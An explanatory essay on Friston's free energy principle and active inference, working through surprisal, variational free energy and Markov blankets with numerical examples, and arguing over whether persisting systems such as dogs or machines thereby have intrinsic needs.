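# Active inference and the free energy principle as a theory of intrinsic need

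## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, argues that any system that persists behaves as if it were minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. He calls this the free energy principle. He first applied it to the brain, then to living things, and eventually to every object that can be distinguished from its surroundings. Some readers go further and conclude that whatever persists, machines included, has a built-in drive to keep existing and so has needs of its own.

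A dog has to keep its body temperature within a range of a few degrees. It shivers and looks for shelter when it cools, and pants and moves into the shade when it overheats. Physiologists call this homeostasis, which means actively keeping a variable within a preferred range. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) identifies homeostasis as the basic biological fact that the free energy principle is meant to explain. Variational free energy alone only measures how far certain mathematical functions differ, so the principle's biological content has to come from another source.

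Much the same description fits some machines. In *Every body's gotta eat*, her doctoral thesis on Friston's theory, the philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022) describes the control centre of Britain's National Grid, a partly automated system outside Reading that holds the country's power lines at 400 kilovolts. When demand rises, the centre calls up reserves, such as the water stored in the mountains above Dinorwig power station. When supply exceeds demand, it lowers the price of electricity. AI systems forecast surges and outages so that it can act before the voltage changes. The centre also runs on electricity, and if the grid failed, its backup generators would power it for only a limited time. The grid therefore also has a variable with a narrow range, a stream of disturbances, and a regulator that stops working if it fails to keep the variable in that range. Whether the centre needs its 400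 kilovolts in the way that the dog needs to stay warm is a harder question, and the answer depends on a handful of technical terms and one ordinary word.

### States, surprisal and models

A *state* is a full set of values, at one moment, for the variables that describe a system: for the dog, its temperature, its heart rate, its position and so on. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, begin with an equation for how states change:

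dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x is the state, f(x) is the flow (the part of the motion that the present state determines), and ω is random fluctuations. The argument is limited to systems with an attracting set, which is a set of states that the system comes to occupy wherever it starts. The states in this set are the system's *characteristic states*.

A *probability distribution* gives each possible state a number for how likely it is, and the numbers add up to one. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, interprets each number as the fraction of time a system spends in that state. If the system's long-run averages settle down, this fraction equals the chance of finding the system in that state at a random moment.

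*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, −ln p. It is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. In an invented example, a dog's temperature is normal 98% of the time, too high 1% of the time and too low 1% of the time. A normal reading then has a surprisal of about 0.02, and a fever about 4.6. The average surprisal, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is called the entropy of the distribution, and here it is about 0.11. If the dog's temperature were equally likely to be in each of the three bands, the entropy would be about 1.1.

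The word "surprise" has misled people. *The free energy principle for action and perception*, a mathematical review by Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), uses "surprisal" instead because "surprise" suggests a feeling. Surprisal refers to how atypical a creature's condition is. A healthy fish is usually in water, so a fish on the bank is in a high-surprisal condition whatever it feels. A dog on the same bank is not, because surprisal is always relative to a probability distribution, and the distribution differs from one kind of creature to another.

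An animal has no direct access to the weather, only to signals from its skin. A *generative model* links the two. It is a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes, which one can write as a product:

p(observation, cause) = p(observation | cause) × p(cause)

The model has two factors. The prior is how likely frost is before any signal arrives, and the likelihood is how probable a given chill on the skin would be if there were frost. Calculating a signal's surprisal from such a model requires summing over every possible cause, which is often impractical. *Variational free energy* is a computable quantity that is never lower than surprisal, so a system that keeps it low also keeps surprisal low. It is different from the thermodynamic free energy that chemists measure.

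Friston's school also speaks of a system's "beliefs". Sánchez-Cañizares (2021) explains in *The Free Energy Principle* that a belief in this sense is a conditional probability distribution about the outside world that the system's physical states encode. Such beliefs need not be anything a creature could put into words, and cells and many other things can have them.

The remaining term, *Markov blanket*, refers to a set of states that separates a system's internal states from external ones. Once the blanket's states are known, the internal and external states are statistically independent, so observing the outside reveals nothing more about the inside. Friston divides the blanket into *sensory states* and *active states*. External states affect sensory states, which affect internal states. Internal states affect active states, which affect the world outside. For the control centre, the sensor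 readings would be the sensory states and the instructions to power stations would be the active states. Friston's own example of a blanket is the surface of a cell. He says a candle flame has no blanket, because gas streaming off the flame destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. How many real things have a Markov blanket is disputed.

### The principle and active inference

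*Active inference* is the account of behaviour that Friston and others have built on the free energy principle. It holds that an agent perceives by updating its beliefs, and acts to bring about the observations it expects or prefers. A dog that feels cold can revise its estimate of the weather, or it can go indoors to feel the warmth it expects. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) similarly distinguishes the free energy principle, the claim that organisms act to stay in their expected states, from active inference, the process of selecting actions that minimise free energy over time.

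Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle with the principle of least action in physics, which does not teach anyone to throw a ball but supplies what a physicist needs to simulate a particular throw. The free energy principle likewise contains no claim about any particular agent. To make a prediction about a dog or a robot, a modeller has to write down a specific generative model for it, and that model is a theory that evidence could refute. A modeller who represents a need for warmth by building an expectation of warmth into an agent is therefore making a definite claim about that agent.

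### From the cortex to every "thing"

The free energy principle began in neuroscience. In *A theory of cortical responses*, Friston (2005) argued that the brain recognises the causes of its sensory input, and learns how those causes produce sensations, by minimising its free energy. The evidence he discussed was specific to neuroscience, such as the mismatch negativity, an electrical brain response to a stimulus that differs from those before it.

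By 2010 Friston had extended the principle to action and was proposing it as a candidate for a unified theory of the brain. He now also gave a biological argument that organisms resist a natural tendency to disorder, and must keep their average surprisal low to do so. Buckley and colleagues list some of the topics that proponents had by then hoped to connect through the principle, from memory, attention and reward to the constructs of Freudian psychoanalysis. In *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain*, Friston (2012) made the broader claim that any self-organising system must maximise the evidence for its own existence. His two examples were a brain and the community of researchers who scan brains.

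The 2013 paper covered living systems in general and reversed the argument. Earlier work had reasoned that biological systems must minimise free energy because a system that did not could not stop its sensory states from dispersing, and so could not exist. Friston found this somewhat tautological and argued instead that any system that exists "will appear to minimize free energy". He supported the claim with what he called a heuristic proof, and with a simulated primordial soup in which simple coupled units organised themselves into something with an inside, an outside and a blanket between them.

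*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) also dropped the restriction to living things. It offers a theory of every "thing", which Friston himself describes as tongue in cheek. In this theory, a thing is anything whose states are separated from everything else by a Markov blanket. His examples include planets, cities, brains and cells, each of which contains smaller things with their own Markov blankets. He treats quantum, statistical and classical mechanics as special cases, and the last part of the monograph covers autonomous things, those whose internal states affect what they do.

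Friston and colleagues state the reversal most plainly. Many biological theories address what things must do in order to exist, whereas theirs addresses what things must do, given that they exist. They concede that the answer is "(almost) tautological". The older question contained a requirement, since it was about what an organism must do to stay alive. It is much less obvious that the newer question contains one, because a description that is true of whatever exists may not identify anything that a thing has to bring about. Anyone who wants to derive needs from the widened principle can therefore apply it to machines, but only in a form that sounds less like a demand.

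### Four meanings of "need"

In one sense, a need is a *condition of persisting*, meaning whatever must hold for something to continue. The dog needs food and the control centre needs power in this sense. Nave points out that the planet's water cycle is also a set of interdependent processes, but nobody now thinks the weather has a stake in its own continuation.

People also talk of need where there is only a *tendency to return* to some state after a disturbance. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whom Nave quotes, gave the examples of a pendulum that comes to hang vertically and a cube that comes to rest flat on one face. He thought such cases differed from the interesting ones only in scale and complexity. But a pendulum stuck at an angle is still a pendulum, so its survival doesn't depend on returning to the vertical. Something can therefore have a need in this sense without having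 one in the previous sense.

A *represented preference* is a target written into a system's own model. Buckley and colleagues describe an organism whose model prescribes a certain local temperature. If the surroundings are too cold, perception cannot make that expectation true, so the organism has to act until its sensations match. They treat the expectation as functioning as a desire. Active inference researchers call such a distribution over outcomes a *prior preference*. Buckley and colleagues also assume that these targets help the organism survive, perhaps because evolution shaped them. The link between the targets and survival depends on that assumption, since the programmer of an artificial agent chooses its target and could choose one that is useless or fatal to the agent.

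The dispute about machines concerns *intrinsic need*, meaning something a system must have to go on existing, where going on matters for the system itself and not only for its users or observers. A power failure would matter a great deal to the people of Britain, but Nave argues that the control centre itself would not care. Its wires and transistors stay intact without current and work again when the supply comes back, whereas a cell cut off from energy falls apart. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that a system would care only if it were an agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards compounds it can metabolise and away from those that inhibit its metabolism.

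### The five premises

The argument from persistence to need runs as follows.

1. What persists stays in characteristic states.
2. Those states have low surprisal on average.
3. One can describe a system with a Markov blanket that stays in them as minimising free energy.
4. It thereby gathers evidence for its own existence.
5. So it has a drive to persist, and needs whatever persisting requires.

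Premise 1 is partly a definition. Friston and colleagues hold that if a thing exists over some timescale, the probabilities of its states do not change over that timescale. This fits a dog over an afternoon better than a dog from embryo to old age. Sánchez-Cañizares notes that it remains controversial whether a steady state can cover a system's whole lifespan.

Premise 2 is restricted to systems that spend nearly all their time in a few states. Such systems have low average surprisal as a matter of arithmetic, as the invented temperatures showed. Friston and colleagues say in a footnote that their formalism applies equally to steady states of high entropy, in which a system is spread over very many states, and that they later narrow it to low-entropy steady states in order to describe biological self-organisation. Premise 1 therefore does not guarantee that a persisting system has low average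 surprisal.

Premise 3 adds a condition and a hedge. The condition is that the system must have a blanket. If Friston was right in 2013 that a flame has no blanket, the premise does not apply to a candle flame, even one that burns all evening. The hedge is the phrase "describe as". In Friston's derivation, the internal and active states of a system with a blanket move, on average and by a winding route, towards the conditions the system is most often in. External states do not influence them directly, and so they behave as if they knew what lay outside.

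Premise 4 restates low surprisal in statistical terms. The evidence for a model is the probability that the model gives to the data, and surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so one rises as the other falls. If one treats the dog as a model of a dog's way of life, each normal temperature reading counts in favour of the model. Philosophers and modellers call this self-evidencing.

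Readers of Friston tend to go beyond his mathematics at premise 5. He comes close to the premise himself in a line from 2012, quoted by Nave, where he hoped to bring all adaptive behaviour under "one simple imperative; avoid surprises and you will last longer". But this is a conditional claim about what a system should do if it wants to last, and it leaves open whether any system wants to. If "needs" in premise 5 means only conditions of persisting, the second half of the premise is true of the dog, the control centre and the water cycle, and hardly anyone would dispute it. People find the claim about intrinsic need exciting or alarming. Critics object that the mathematics covers fewer systems than its proponents suppose, that a principle true by definition cannot show what any particular system needs, and that a description which fits pendulums as well as people leaves out whatever makes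 persisting matter to the one who persists.

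## Free energy: how perception and action reduce it

According to premise 3, one can describe a persisting system as minimising variational free energy. The implications depend on what free energy measures, which we can illustrate with a very simple invented creature.

The creature is in either a warm place or a cold place. Its generative model gives the warm place a prior probability of 0.9 and the cold place 0.1. In the warm place it feels warm with probability 0.8 and cold with 0.2, and in the cold place these probabilities are reversed. It now feels cold.

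### Why surprisal is hard to compute

The creature could have come to feel cold in either place, so the probability of the feeling is a sum of two terms:

p(feels cold) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

The surprisal is therefore −ln 0.26, or 1.347. By Bayes' theorem, dividing each term in the sum by the total gives the posterior, the updated probability that the creature is in each place. For the warm place, this is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.692. Although the creature feels cold, it should still think it is probably somewhere warm, because cold places are rare in its model.

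A real animal's chill could come from wind, shade, wet fur, a fever or any combination of these. A hundred causes that are each present or absent make 2^100 combinations, roughly 10^30, and the sum has a term for every one. *Free energy*, a guide to the theory for philosophers (Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff, 2022), notes that the calculation usually becomes intractable when causes vary continuously and the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many points. Without the total, an animal can't calculate the surprisal or the posterior.

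The usual way round this is variational inference. It begins with a provisional set of beliefs, q(c), which gives a probability to each possible cause c. Variational free energy compares these beliefs with the probabilities that the model gives to each cause together with the observation o:

F = Σ q(c) ln [q(c) / p(o, c)]

This sum also runs over every cause, but it can be easier to compute than surprisal because of where the logarithm appears. Surprisal is the logarithm of a sum, which generally can't be broken into parts. Free energy is an average of logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. So if the model is a product of factors that each involve only a few causes, and the beliefs treat the causes as independent of one another, the calculation splits into many short sums. Statisticians call treating the causes as independent in this way the mean-field approximation.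 It may prevent the beliefs from matching the exact posterior.

### The bound and its two forms

The joint probability p(o, c) equals p(c | o) × p(o), where p(c | o) is the exact posterior. Substituting this into the definition gives:

F = Σ q(c) ln [q(c) / p(c | o)] − ln p(o)

The last term is the surprisal. The sum before it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the beliefs q(c) are from the posterior p(c | o). It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. Because ln z never exceeds z − 1, the average of ln [p(c | o) / q(c)] under q never exceeds 1 − 1 = 0, and the divergence is minus that average. Free energy can therefore equal surprisal but never be lower.

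Surprisal doesn't depend on the creature's beliefs, q, so revising them can lower free energy, F, only by narrowing the gap between F and surprisal. The creature can do this without knowing how wide the gap is, by adjusting its beliefs step by step and keeping the changes that lower F.

One can also write the joint probability as p(o | c) × p(c), the likelihood times the prior. The same definition then becomes:

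F = Σ q(c) ln [q(c) / p(c)] − Σ q(c) ln p(o | c)

Active inference researchers call the first sum complexity and the second accuracy, so free energy is complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far the beliefs have moved from the prior. Accuracy increases as the believed causes better predict the observation. Mann and colleagues present the same terms as two penalties, one for overfitting (fitting beliefs too closely to a single observation) and one for failing to explain the data. *Forced Friends*, a 2024 critique of the free energy principle, uses their formula, so both sides agree on at least the algebra.

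Four possible beliefs for the creature that feels cold score as follows.

| Probability it gives to the warm place | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the prior, unchanged) | 0 | −1.471 | 1.471 |
| 0.692 (the exact posterior) | 0.164 | −1.183 | 1.347 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | −0.916 | 1.427 |
| 0 (certain that the place is cold) | 2.303 | −0.223 | 2.526 |

If the creature keeps its prior beliefs, complexity is zero, but those beliefs explain the chill badly. If it becomes certain that it is in the cold place, it explains the chill well but has the highest free energy of the four, because cold places are rare in its model. Exact updating lowers free energy to 1.347, which is the surprisal and the lowest value any belief can reach.

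### What action changes

The creature now has the best beliefs available, but its chill is as improbable as before. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, a 2025 paper that applies active inference to games, gives the example of seeing an elephant in an office. Remembering that there is a circus in town partly explains the elephant, but elephants in offices are still rare.

The creature can lower its surprisal only by feeling something else. If it moves and feels warm, that feeling has a probability of 0.74 and a surprisal of 0.301. Free energy is 0.814 while the creature still holds the beliefs it formed from the chill. Once it updates on the new feeling and gives the warm place a probability of 0.973, free energy falls to 0.301, the same as the surprisal. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager and Hyland, 2025) describes perception and action as complementary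 strategies for lowering free energy. In this example, perception tightens the bound on surprisal, while action changes the observation and therefore the surprisal itself.

Moving doesn't guarantee that the creature will feel warm, since it feels cold a fifth of the time even in the warm place. But moving does lower average surprisal, from 1.138 in the cold place to 0.510 in the warm one. A creature that has to choose before it knows what it will feel needs a way to score possible futures, and active inference uses expected free energy for this.

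### What the example takes for granted

The creature seeks warmth only because its model already gives warmth a high probability. If the prior were 0.1 for the warm place and 0.9 for the cold one, feeling cold would have a surprisal of 0.301 and feeling warm 1.347. The creature would then lower its free energy by moving to the cold place, even if the cold would kill it. With equal priors, both feelings have a surprisal of 0.693, so the creature has nothing to gain by moving.

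The example also holds the model fixed, which active inference doesn't require. Many active inference agents learn, and a creature that stayed in the cold long enough could learn that cold places are common. As its prior for the cold place approached one, the surprisal of feeling cold would fall towards 0.223, even though the creature hadn't moved. It would have got used to the cold. Animals do get used to some things, but a dog can't get used to a body temperature of 20 degrees. If a prior is to represent a need, something has to stop the creature from unlearning it.

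The 0.9 could be a record of where the creature has been or a target for where it should be. Mann and colleagues consider it unorthodox that active inference researchers often read one distribution both ways within the same equation, and they think this needs justification. Where such a prior comes from is a separate question from how free energy works given that prior.

### Nats and joules

All these figures are in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms would give bits, and 1.347 nats is 1.943 bits. Neither is a unit of energy. Updating its beliefs lowers the creature's free energy by 0.124 nats but doesn't make the creature warmer or better fed.

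Thermodynamic free energy is measured in joules. The Helmholtz free energy is E − TS, where E is a system's energy, T its temperature and S its thermodynamic entropy. It is the most work the system can do at constant temperature and volume. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* illustrates this with molecules in a box. Their motion can drive a turbine if they all move to the left, but only part of the same energy is usable when it is spread over random motion.

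Variational free energy shares its name with free energy in physics because the two have the same form. It equals the average of −ln p(o, c) under the beliefs, minus the entropy of the beliefs. *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints*, a paper on learning in neural circuits, calls this the "energy minus entropy" form. In many physical systems, high-energy states are improbable, so −ln p can stand in for energy. For the creature whose beliefs are still at the prior, the free energy is 1.796 − 0.325 = 1.471, as before.

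Physicists devised the method for systems whose statistical properties were too hard to calculate directly. They defined a simpler distribution and adjusted it until its variational free energy was as low as possible. According to Mann and colleagues, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others were using the term in a purely statistical sense by 1989. One of the resulting neural networks, the Helmholtz machine, was named after Hermann von Helmholtz, who introduced free energy in thermodynamics and proposed that perception relies on internal models, but never connected the two ideas.

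Landauer's principle nonetheless links information to physical energy. Resolving one bit takes at least ln 2 times Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, a 2013 paper by Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston, goes further and argues that minimising complexity also minimises Helmholtz free energy, provided the brain still represents its sensory inputs accurately. A brain that predicts well would therefore also use little energy. The accuracy condition matters because the creature's exact update raised complexity from 0 to 0.164 even as it lowered variational free energy.

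Using little energy is also different from having a supply of it. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith (2024), in *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit*, point out that bacteria, robots and computer simulations all need a supply of thermodynamic free energy. Formal work on active inference has mostly treated food as one more preferred observation, which makes it hard to distinguish looking for fuel from pursuing any other goal. This matters for claims about need because a robot whose model leaves out its battery could have very low variational free energy until the battery ran out.

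The literature doesn't always distinguish thermodynamic free energy from the statistical kind. *Knowing one's place*, a 2015 paper on how cells form patterns, uses "thermodynamic free energy" for a statistical quantity, the logarithm of model evidence. A claim that a system "must minimise free energy" may therefore be about the statistical kind, in which case it doesn't imply that the system needs food.

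### Avoiding unlikely states without a model

Mann and colleagues simulated two agents whose surface temperature could safely range from −3 to 3 units. An agent died if its temperature reached −4 or 4. At each step the temperature rose or fell by one unit, and the agent could choose the direction with 95% reliability. The "smart" agent pushed the temperature up if it was at or below zero and down otherwise. The "oblivious" agent chose up or down with equal probability. In the run they report, the smart agent's free energy stayed around 2 nats, while the oblivious agent drifted to a temperature of 4 and died after 80 steps, when its free energy became infinite.

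The smart agent follows a rule with a single comparison in it. It has no set of beliefs to update and calculates no bound, although one can describe it as minimising free energy. Mann and colleagues say that its free energy would be the same whatever beliefs one attributed to it. That is slightly too strong, since free energy also depends on how confident the beliefs are, but in this model confidence can change the value by at most 0.69 nats. Free energy becomes infinite at death because the modellers gave fatal temperatures a probability of zero, and any function that contains the logarithm of 1/p becomes infinite when p is zero. The result therefore establishes no more than the "rather banal point" that systems only ever occupy states they can survive.

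Adding any non-negative number to surprisal gives an upper bound on it, so free energy is only one of many such bounds. Mann and colleagues conclude that proponents need a further premise to single out variational free energy. The premise usually offered is that organisms can't evaluate surprisal directly, but writers give different reasons. Friston argued in 2002 that the visual system can't invert the process that produces its input, because no calculation recovers the parts of an object that another object hides. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy wrote in 2013 that a creature would have to average over an infinite number of copies of itself to evaluate surprisal. Neither reason applies to the creature in the warm and cold places, which could find its surprisal by adding 0.18 and 0.08, so its staying warm wouldn't be evidence that it used an approximation.

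Proponents can reply that the principle never required one, since premise 3 is only a claim about how one can describe a system. This reply protects the premise but limits what it can explain. Mann and colleagues compare a ball bearing that rolls to the lowest nearby point with an animal that seeks low ground to evade predators. One can describe both as minimising gravitational potential energy, but the description gives no reason to think the ball represents anything and doesn't explain how the animal finds its way down.

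Claims about a particular mechanism need evidence of their own. In 2007 Friston and Klaas Stephan proposed that the brain uses a mean-field approximation. Neuroscientists could test this by looking for brain structures that correspond to the approximation's separate parts and change as the theory predicts. Da Costa and others later favoured a different approximation as the most biologically plausible. Mann and colleagues object that this approximation seems to be merely the most accurate technique with a known neural implementation, and that nobody has shown the brain uses the most accurate one.

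## Self-evidencing and the step from persistence to drive

Friston claims to derive the free energy description of a system from little more than the fact that the system persists, though the description may leave the system's mechanism open. He starts with random motion and ends with something one can call a belief. Whether the derivation also supports a drive depends on what each step assumes.

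### From random motion to beliefs

Friston starts from the equation dx/dt = f(x) + ω, where f(x) is the flow and ω the random fluctuations. In an invented example, x is a dog's temperature minus its normal temperature, in degrees, and the flow is −0.5x degrees an hour. If the dog is one degree too warm, the flow cools it at half a degree an hour, and if it is one degree too cold, the flow warms it at the same rate. The fluctuations ω are small random influences that push its temperature up and down.

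Nobody can predict the exact course of such a temperature, but physicists can use the Fokker–Planck equation to calculate how the probability of each temperature changes over time. The next step is to assume that these probabilities have stopped changing. The resulting distribution over states is called a steady-state density. If the strength of the fluctuations, Γ, is 0.02 in the example, this density is a bell curve centred on the normal temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees.

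The derivation assumes the steady state. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) describes this assumption as made "stipulatively". *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) examines what a system must do to maintain a steady state, and sets aside whether the system has one and how it gets there. Living things need a constant supply of energy to stay in such a state, which is why physicists call it a nonequilibrium steady state.

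Given the steady state, one can rewrite the flow in terms of surprisal, here written ℑ(x). Leaving out a correction term:

f(x) = Q∇ℑ(x) − Γ∇ℑ(x)

Here ∇ℑ(x) is the slope of surprisal at x. The term with Γ moves the system down the slope, towards more probable states. The term with Q moves it across the slope, between states of equal probability, so its path winds.

A single variable such as temperature has no sideways direction, so only the term with Γ remains. In the example, surprisal is 12.5x² plus a constant. One degree from normal, its slope is 25, and multiplying by 0.02 gives the half a degree an hour that the example started with. The dog's temperature moves towards its probable values, but those values are probable only because the flow leads to them. The formula is the same flow in new notation, so it can't explain why the dog cools. Explaining that would require looking at panting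 and the blood vessels in the dog's skin.

The next step divides the states into internal, blanket and external ones. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) uses vision as an example. An object's position is an external state, the information falling on the retina is a blanket state, and activity in the visual cortex is an internal state. External states don't directly affect the flow of internal and active states, so Friston averages over the external states. He finds that internal and active states tend to move towards the most probable combinations of internal and blanket states. External states help determine which combinations are probable, so the motion seems to take account of them.

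To connect this to beliefs, one uses the fact that each blanket state has both an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. One can therefore let the internal state stand for the distribution, as the height of a column of mercury stands for a temperature. Free energy is then the surprisal of the internal and blanket states, plus the divergence between this encoded belief and the exact posterior. If the pairing is exact, the divergence is zero, so free energy falls as the system's states become more probable. Friston says that *if* one interprets internal states as encoding beliefs, one can describe their motion as minimising free energy.

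### The primordial soup

Friston illustrated the derivation with a simulation of 128 "subsystems", which one can think of as large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and three electrochemical variables that fluctuate chaotically. Subsystems less than one unit apart affect each other's electrochemical states. They repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other more weakly if their electrochemical states are in step. Friston added friction, random noise and a force that pulls everything towards the centre. He also stopped a randomly chosen third of the subsystems from influencing the electrochemical states of others.

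Some settings produced a gas and others something like a crystal. In some runs, the subsystems blew each other apart so violently that the long-run averages never settled. Under most settings, however, the soup became a stable cluster whose parts kept moving, after about 1,000 seconds of simulated time.

To find a "thing" in the soup, Friston recorded which subsystems had come close enough to interact during the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run. He then calculated how strongly each one belonged to the most interconnected group and defined the eight with the highest scores as internal. The pattern of influences determined which subsystems formed their blanket.

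The eight internal subsystems lay close together, as expected from how Friston chose them, and the blanket surrounded them. Within the blanket, the active subsystems supported the sensory ones, somewhat as a cell's internal skeleton supports its membrane. The subsystems that couldn't influence others had moved to the edge of the soup, and none of them was among the internal eight in any run. The selection rule probably contributed to their absence, since a subsystem without influence has fewer connections.

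To test whether the internal states carried information about the outside, Friston used their electrochemical activity to predict the movements of the 82 external subsystems. For five of them, the fit was better than any he got after reversing the external movements in time, which destroys any real relationship. The best-predicted subsystem was the one farthest away. But the analysis included internal activity from up to 16 seconds before and after each movement, so a good fit is evidence that the two were correlated, not that the internal states anticipated the movements. Friston asks whether internal states predict external events or help to cause them.

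Finally, he damaged the cluster by preventing the internal, active or sensory subsystems from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical states. Over the next 512 seconds the undamaged cluster kept its shape, but each damaged one fell apart. When he disabled the internal subsystems, they drifted out through their own blanket.

None of the simulation's equations contained free energy, a belief or a target shape, so the cluster's structure did emerge. But Friston had built in the pull towards the centre, the short range of the interactions and the attraction between subsystems that are in step. Subsystems can't easily stay in step if they can't influence each other, so one would expect the damaged clusters to lose cohesion. The simulation therefore illustrates how parts can depend on each other's activity to keep a shared structure, even though nothing in it aims to do so. Friston himself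 calls the resulting homeostasis "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests".

Later work often assumes beliefs from the start. In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues argued that organisms consist of blankets nested within blankets, but acknowledged that they had not shown that such nesting emerges. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (2020) takes up that problem by examining which prior beliefs the parts need in order to form a larger blanket.

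### Self-evidencing and the first prior

Premise 4 restated low surprisal as evidence, and Hohwy has built a theory of mind on this idea. In *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026), Hohwy says that self-evidencing occurs when a model of the world exists because it explains observations, which then become evidence for the model. When a dog expects warmth, acts on that expectation and finds warmth, it gains evidence for its model. The dog also survives, and so does its model.

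The word "because" makes this definition more demanding than the earlier argument in *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle* (Hohwy, 2020), which moves from existence to evidence by much the same steps as premises 1, 2 and 4. Those steps alone would fit a boulder, although Hohwy applies them only to self-organising systems. The definition doesn't fit a boulder, whose existence doesn't depend on a model explaining its observations.

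A prior that represents a need must also be hard to unlearn, as a dog's expectation of a normal body temperature seems to be. Micah Allen and Manos Tsakiris, who study how the brain monitors the body, propose that the body supplies a "first prior". *More Than Words Can Say*, a review about difficulty identifying one's emotions, reports their claim that bodily self-regulation has a privileged status because survival requires it. *Multisensory decisions from self to world* describes first priors as fundamental rules that guide learning. The first prior can be expressed as the belief that one will continue to exist.

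Hunger fits this account. When a dog hasn't eaten, signals from its stomach and blood are improbable under its model of a healthy dog. Inferring that it missed a meal won't bring those signals back into the expected range, but eating will, so the dog looks for food. Hohwy gives a similar account of keeping warm, in which an agent that expects not to be too cold compares possible courses of action and puts on a coat. In *Hierarchical inference and the recapitulating, self-evidencing, slowing brain* (2015), he adds that input the brain can't explain away is evidence that it is straying from its expected states, and that the further it strays, the more we should expect it to cease to exist. On this view, hunger is early evidence against the belief that one will continue to exist.

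However, we can explain why an animal eats without assuming it believes that it will continue to exist. An animal that expected a certain blood sugar, temperature and level of hydration would eat, shelter and drink, and might live a long time without representing its survival. An observer could sum up these expectations as a belief in continued existence, but the animal would be acting on the separate expectations. Acting on them can also harm the animal. For example, a dog that eats chocolate satisfies its hunger but may die of poisoning.

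### Three readings of "must"

Premise 5 says that a persisting system has a drive to persist. Much of its appeal comes from the word "must", as in Hohwy's statement that any self-organising system at nonequilibrium steady state "must minimize its free energy". This could mean any of the following:

- *Consequence*: if something persists, one will find it in its characteristic states.
- *Condition*: if something is to persist, it has to return to those states after a disturbance.
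- *Striving*: it tries to return to those states.

By definition, a system with a narrow steady-state density spends most of its time in a few states. This doesn't show that anything drives the system to stay in them, just as being unmarried by definition doesn't give a bachelor any drive to stay single.

If we remove the flow from the dog example and keep the fluctuations, the variance of the dog's temperature grows by 0.04 every hour. After 100 hours the standard deviation is 2 degrees instead of 0.2, and it keeps growing, so there is no steady state. The temperature can stay near normal only if something brings it back.

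Striving doesn't follow from either. Suppose the dog dies and its body cools to room temperature. Draughts and patches of sunlight still disturb the body's temperature, and it still returns. If x is now the difference from room temperature, the same equation applies with different numbers. The body is usually near room temperature and has to exchange heat with the room to stay there, but nobody thinks it is trying to. The same mathematics describes both returns, so something else must make the living dog's return a case of striving.

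A living dog uses energy to stay away from equilibrium, whereas a corpse at room temperature is in equilibrium. A proponent might cite this difference in reply, but it doesn't separate systems that strive from those that don't either. A tornado doesn't try to keep spinning, yet Hohwy mentions tornadoes as a possible example of a non-biological system at nonequilibrium steady state.

Evidence of striving would look more like the behavior of a dog that finds the kitchen door shut. The dog tries another door, or whines until somebody lets it in. It pursues the same goal by different means, and an observer can see this without a theory of steady states.

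Friston says in his 2013 paper that he has considered inference only as something that emerges from self-organisation, and not the prior beliefs underlying it. He then asks what would happen if systems *believed* that their attracting sets had low entropy, that is, that the systems usually occupy only a few states. This belief could guide action, but the derivation doesn't supply it.

### Does the principle supply a norm?

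Hohwy thinks the principle does contain a "should". Suppose an animal has always inferred "dog" in response to dogs, and one day infers "dog" in response to a sheep. This seems to be a mistake, but the animal's past behaviour is equally consistent with its having used the concept "dog-or-sheep" all along, in which case it is right. Hohwy raises the same problem about the body. If an agent's heart rate rises above its set point, what makes this a violation rather than a sign that the agent expected either rate?

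He considers two ways of giving the system a standard. Training it on labelled examples only gives it more sensations to interpret. Wiring the answer into it determines what it *would* do, but seems to leave no separate fact about what it *should* do.

Hohwy solves this by using the exact posterior as the standard. Bayes' theorem specifies how much weight to give prior beliefs and evidence, so the exact posterior is what the system should believe. The system doesn't know this posterior but can approach it by lowering free energy. If the creature that felt cold had become certain that it was in the cold place, it would have violated this standard by giving its prior too little weight.

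The system can still make mistakes, because free energy needs to fall only on average over time. Hohwy holds that it needs no further rule telling it to minimise free energy, because following this rule is equivalent to existing. He says his solution reduces "the 'would' and the 'should' jointly to the 'is' of existence".

This gives the system a norm for inference, whereas premise 5 requires a norm on which ceasing to exist is a failure. The creature whose prior favoured the cold place could go there and die without violating Bayes' theorem. Hohwy distinguishes his view, that systems infer their own goals, from the idea that they minimise surprise to achieve a known goal of survival.

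Hohwy could reply that inference and existence can't be separated in this way for long, since a creature that kept seeking fatal states would not be a self-organising system at steady state. But a thing can fail to persist without failing by its own standard. An iceberg that melts stops being an iceberg, but it hasn't made a mistake. If existing just is minimising free energy, a dog that dies has likewise only stopped fitting a description. Death is the dog's own failure only if the dog was already trying to persist, and premise 5 is supposed to establish that drive.

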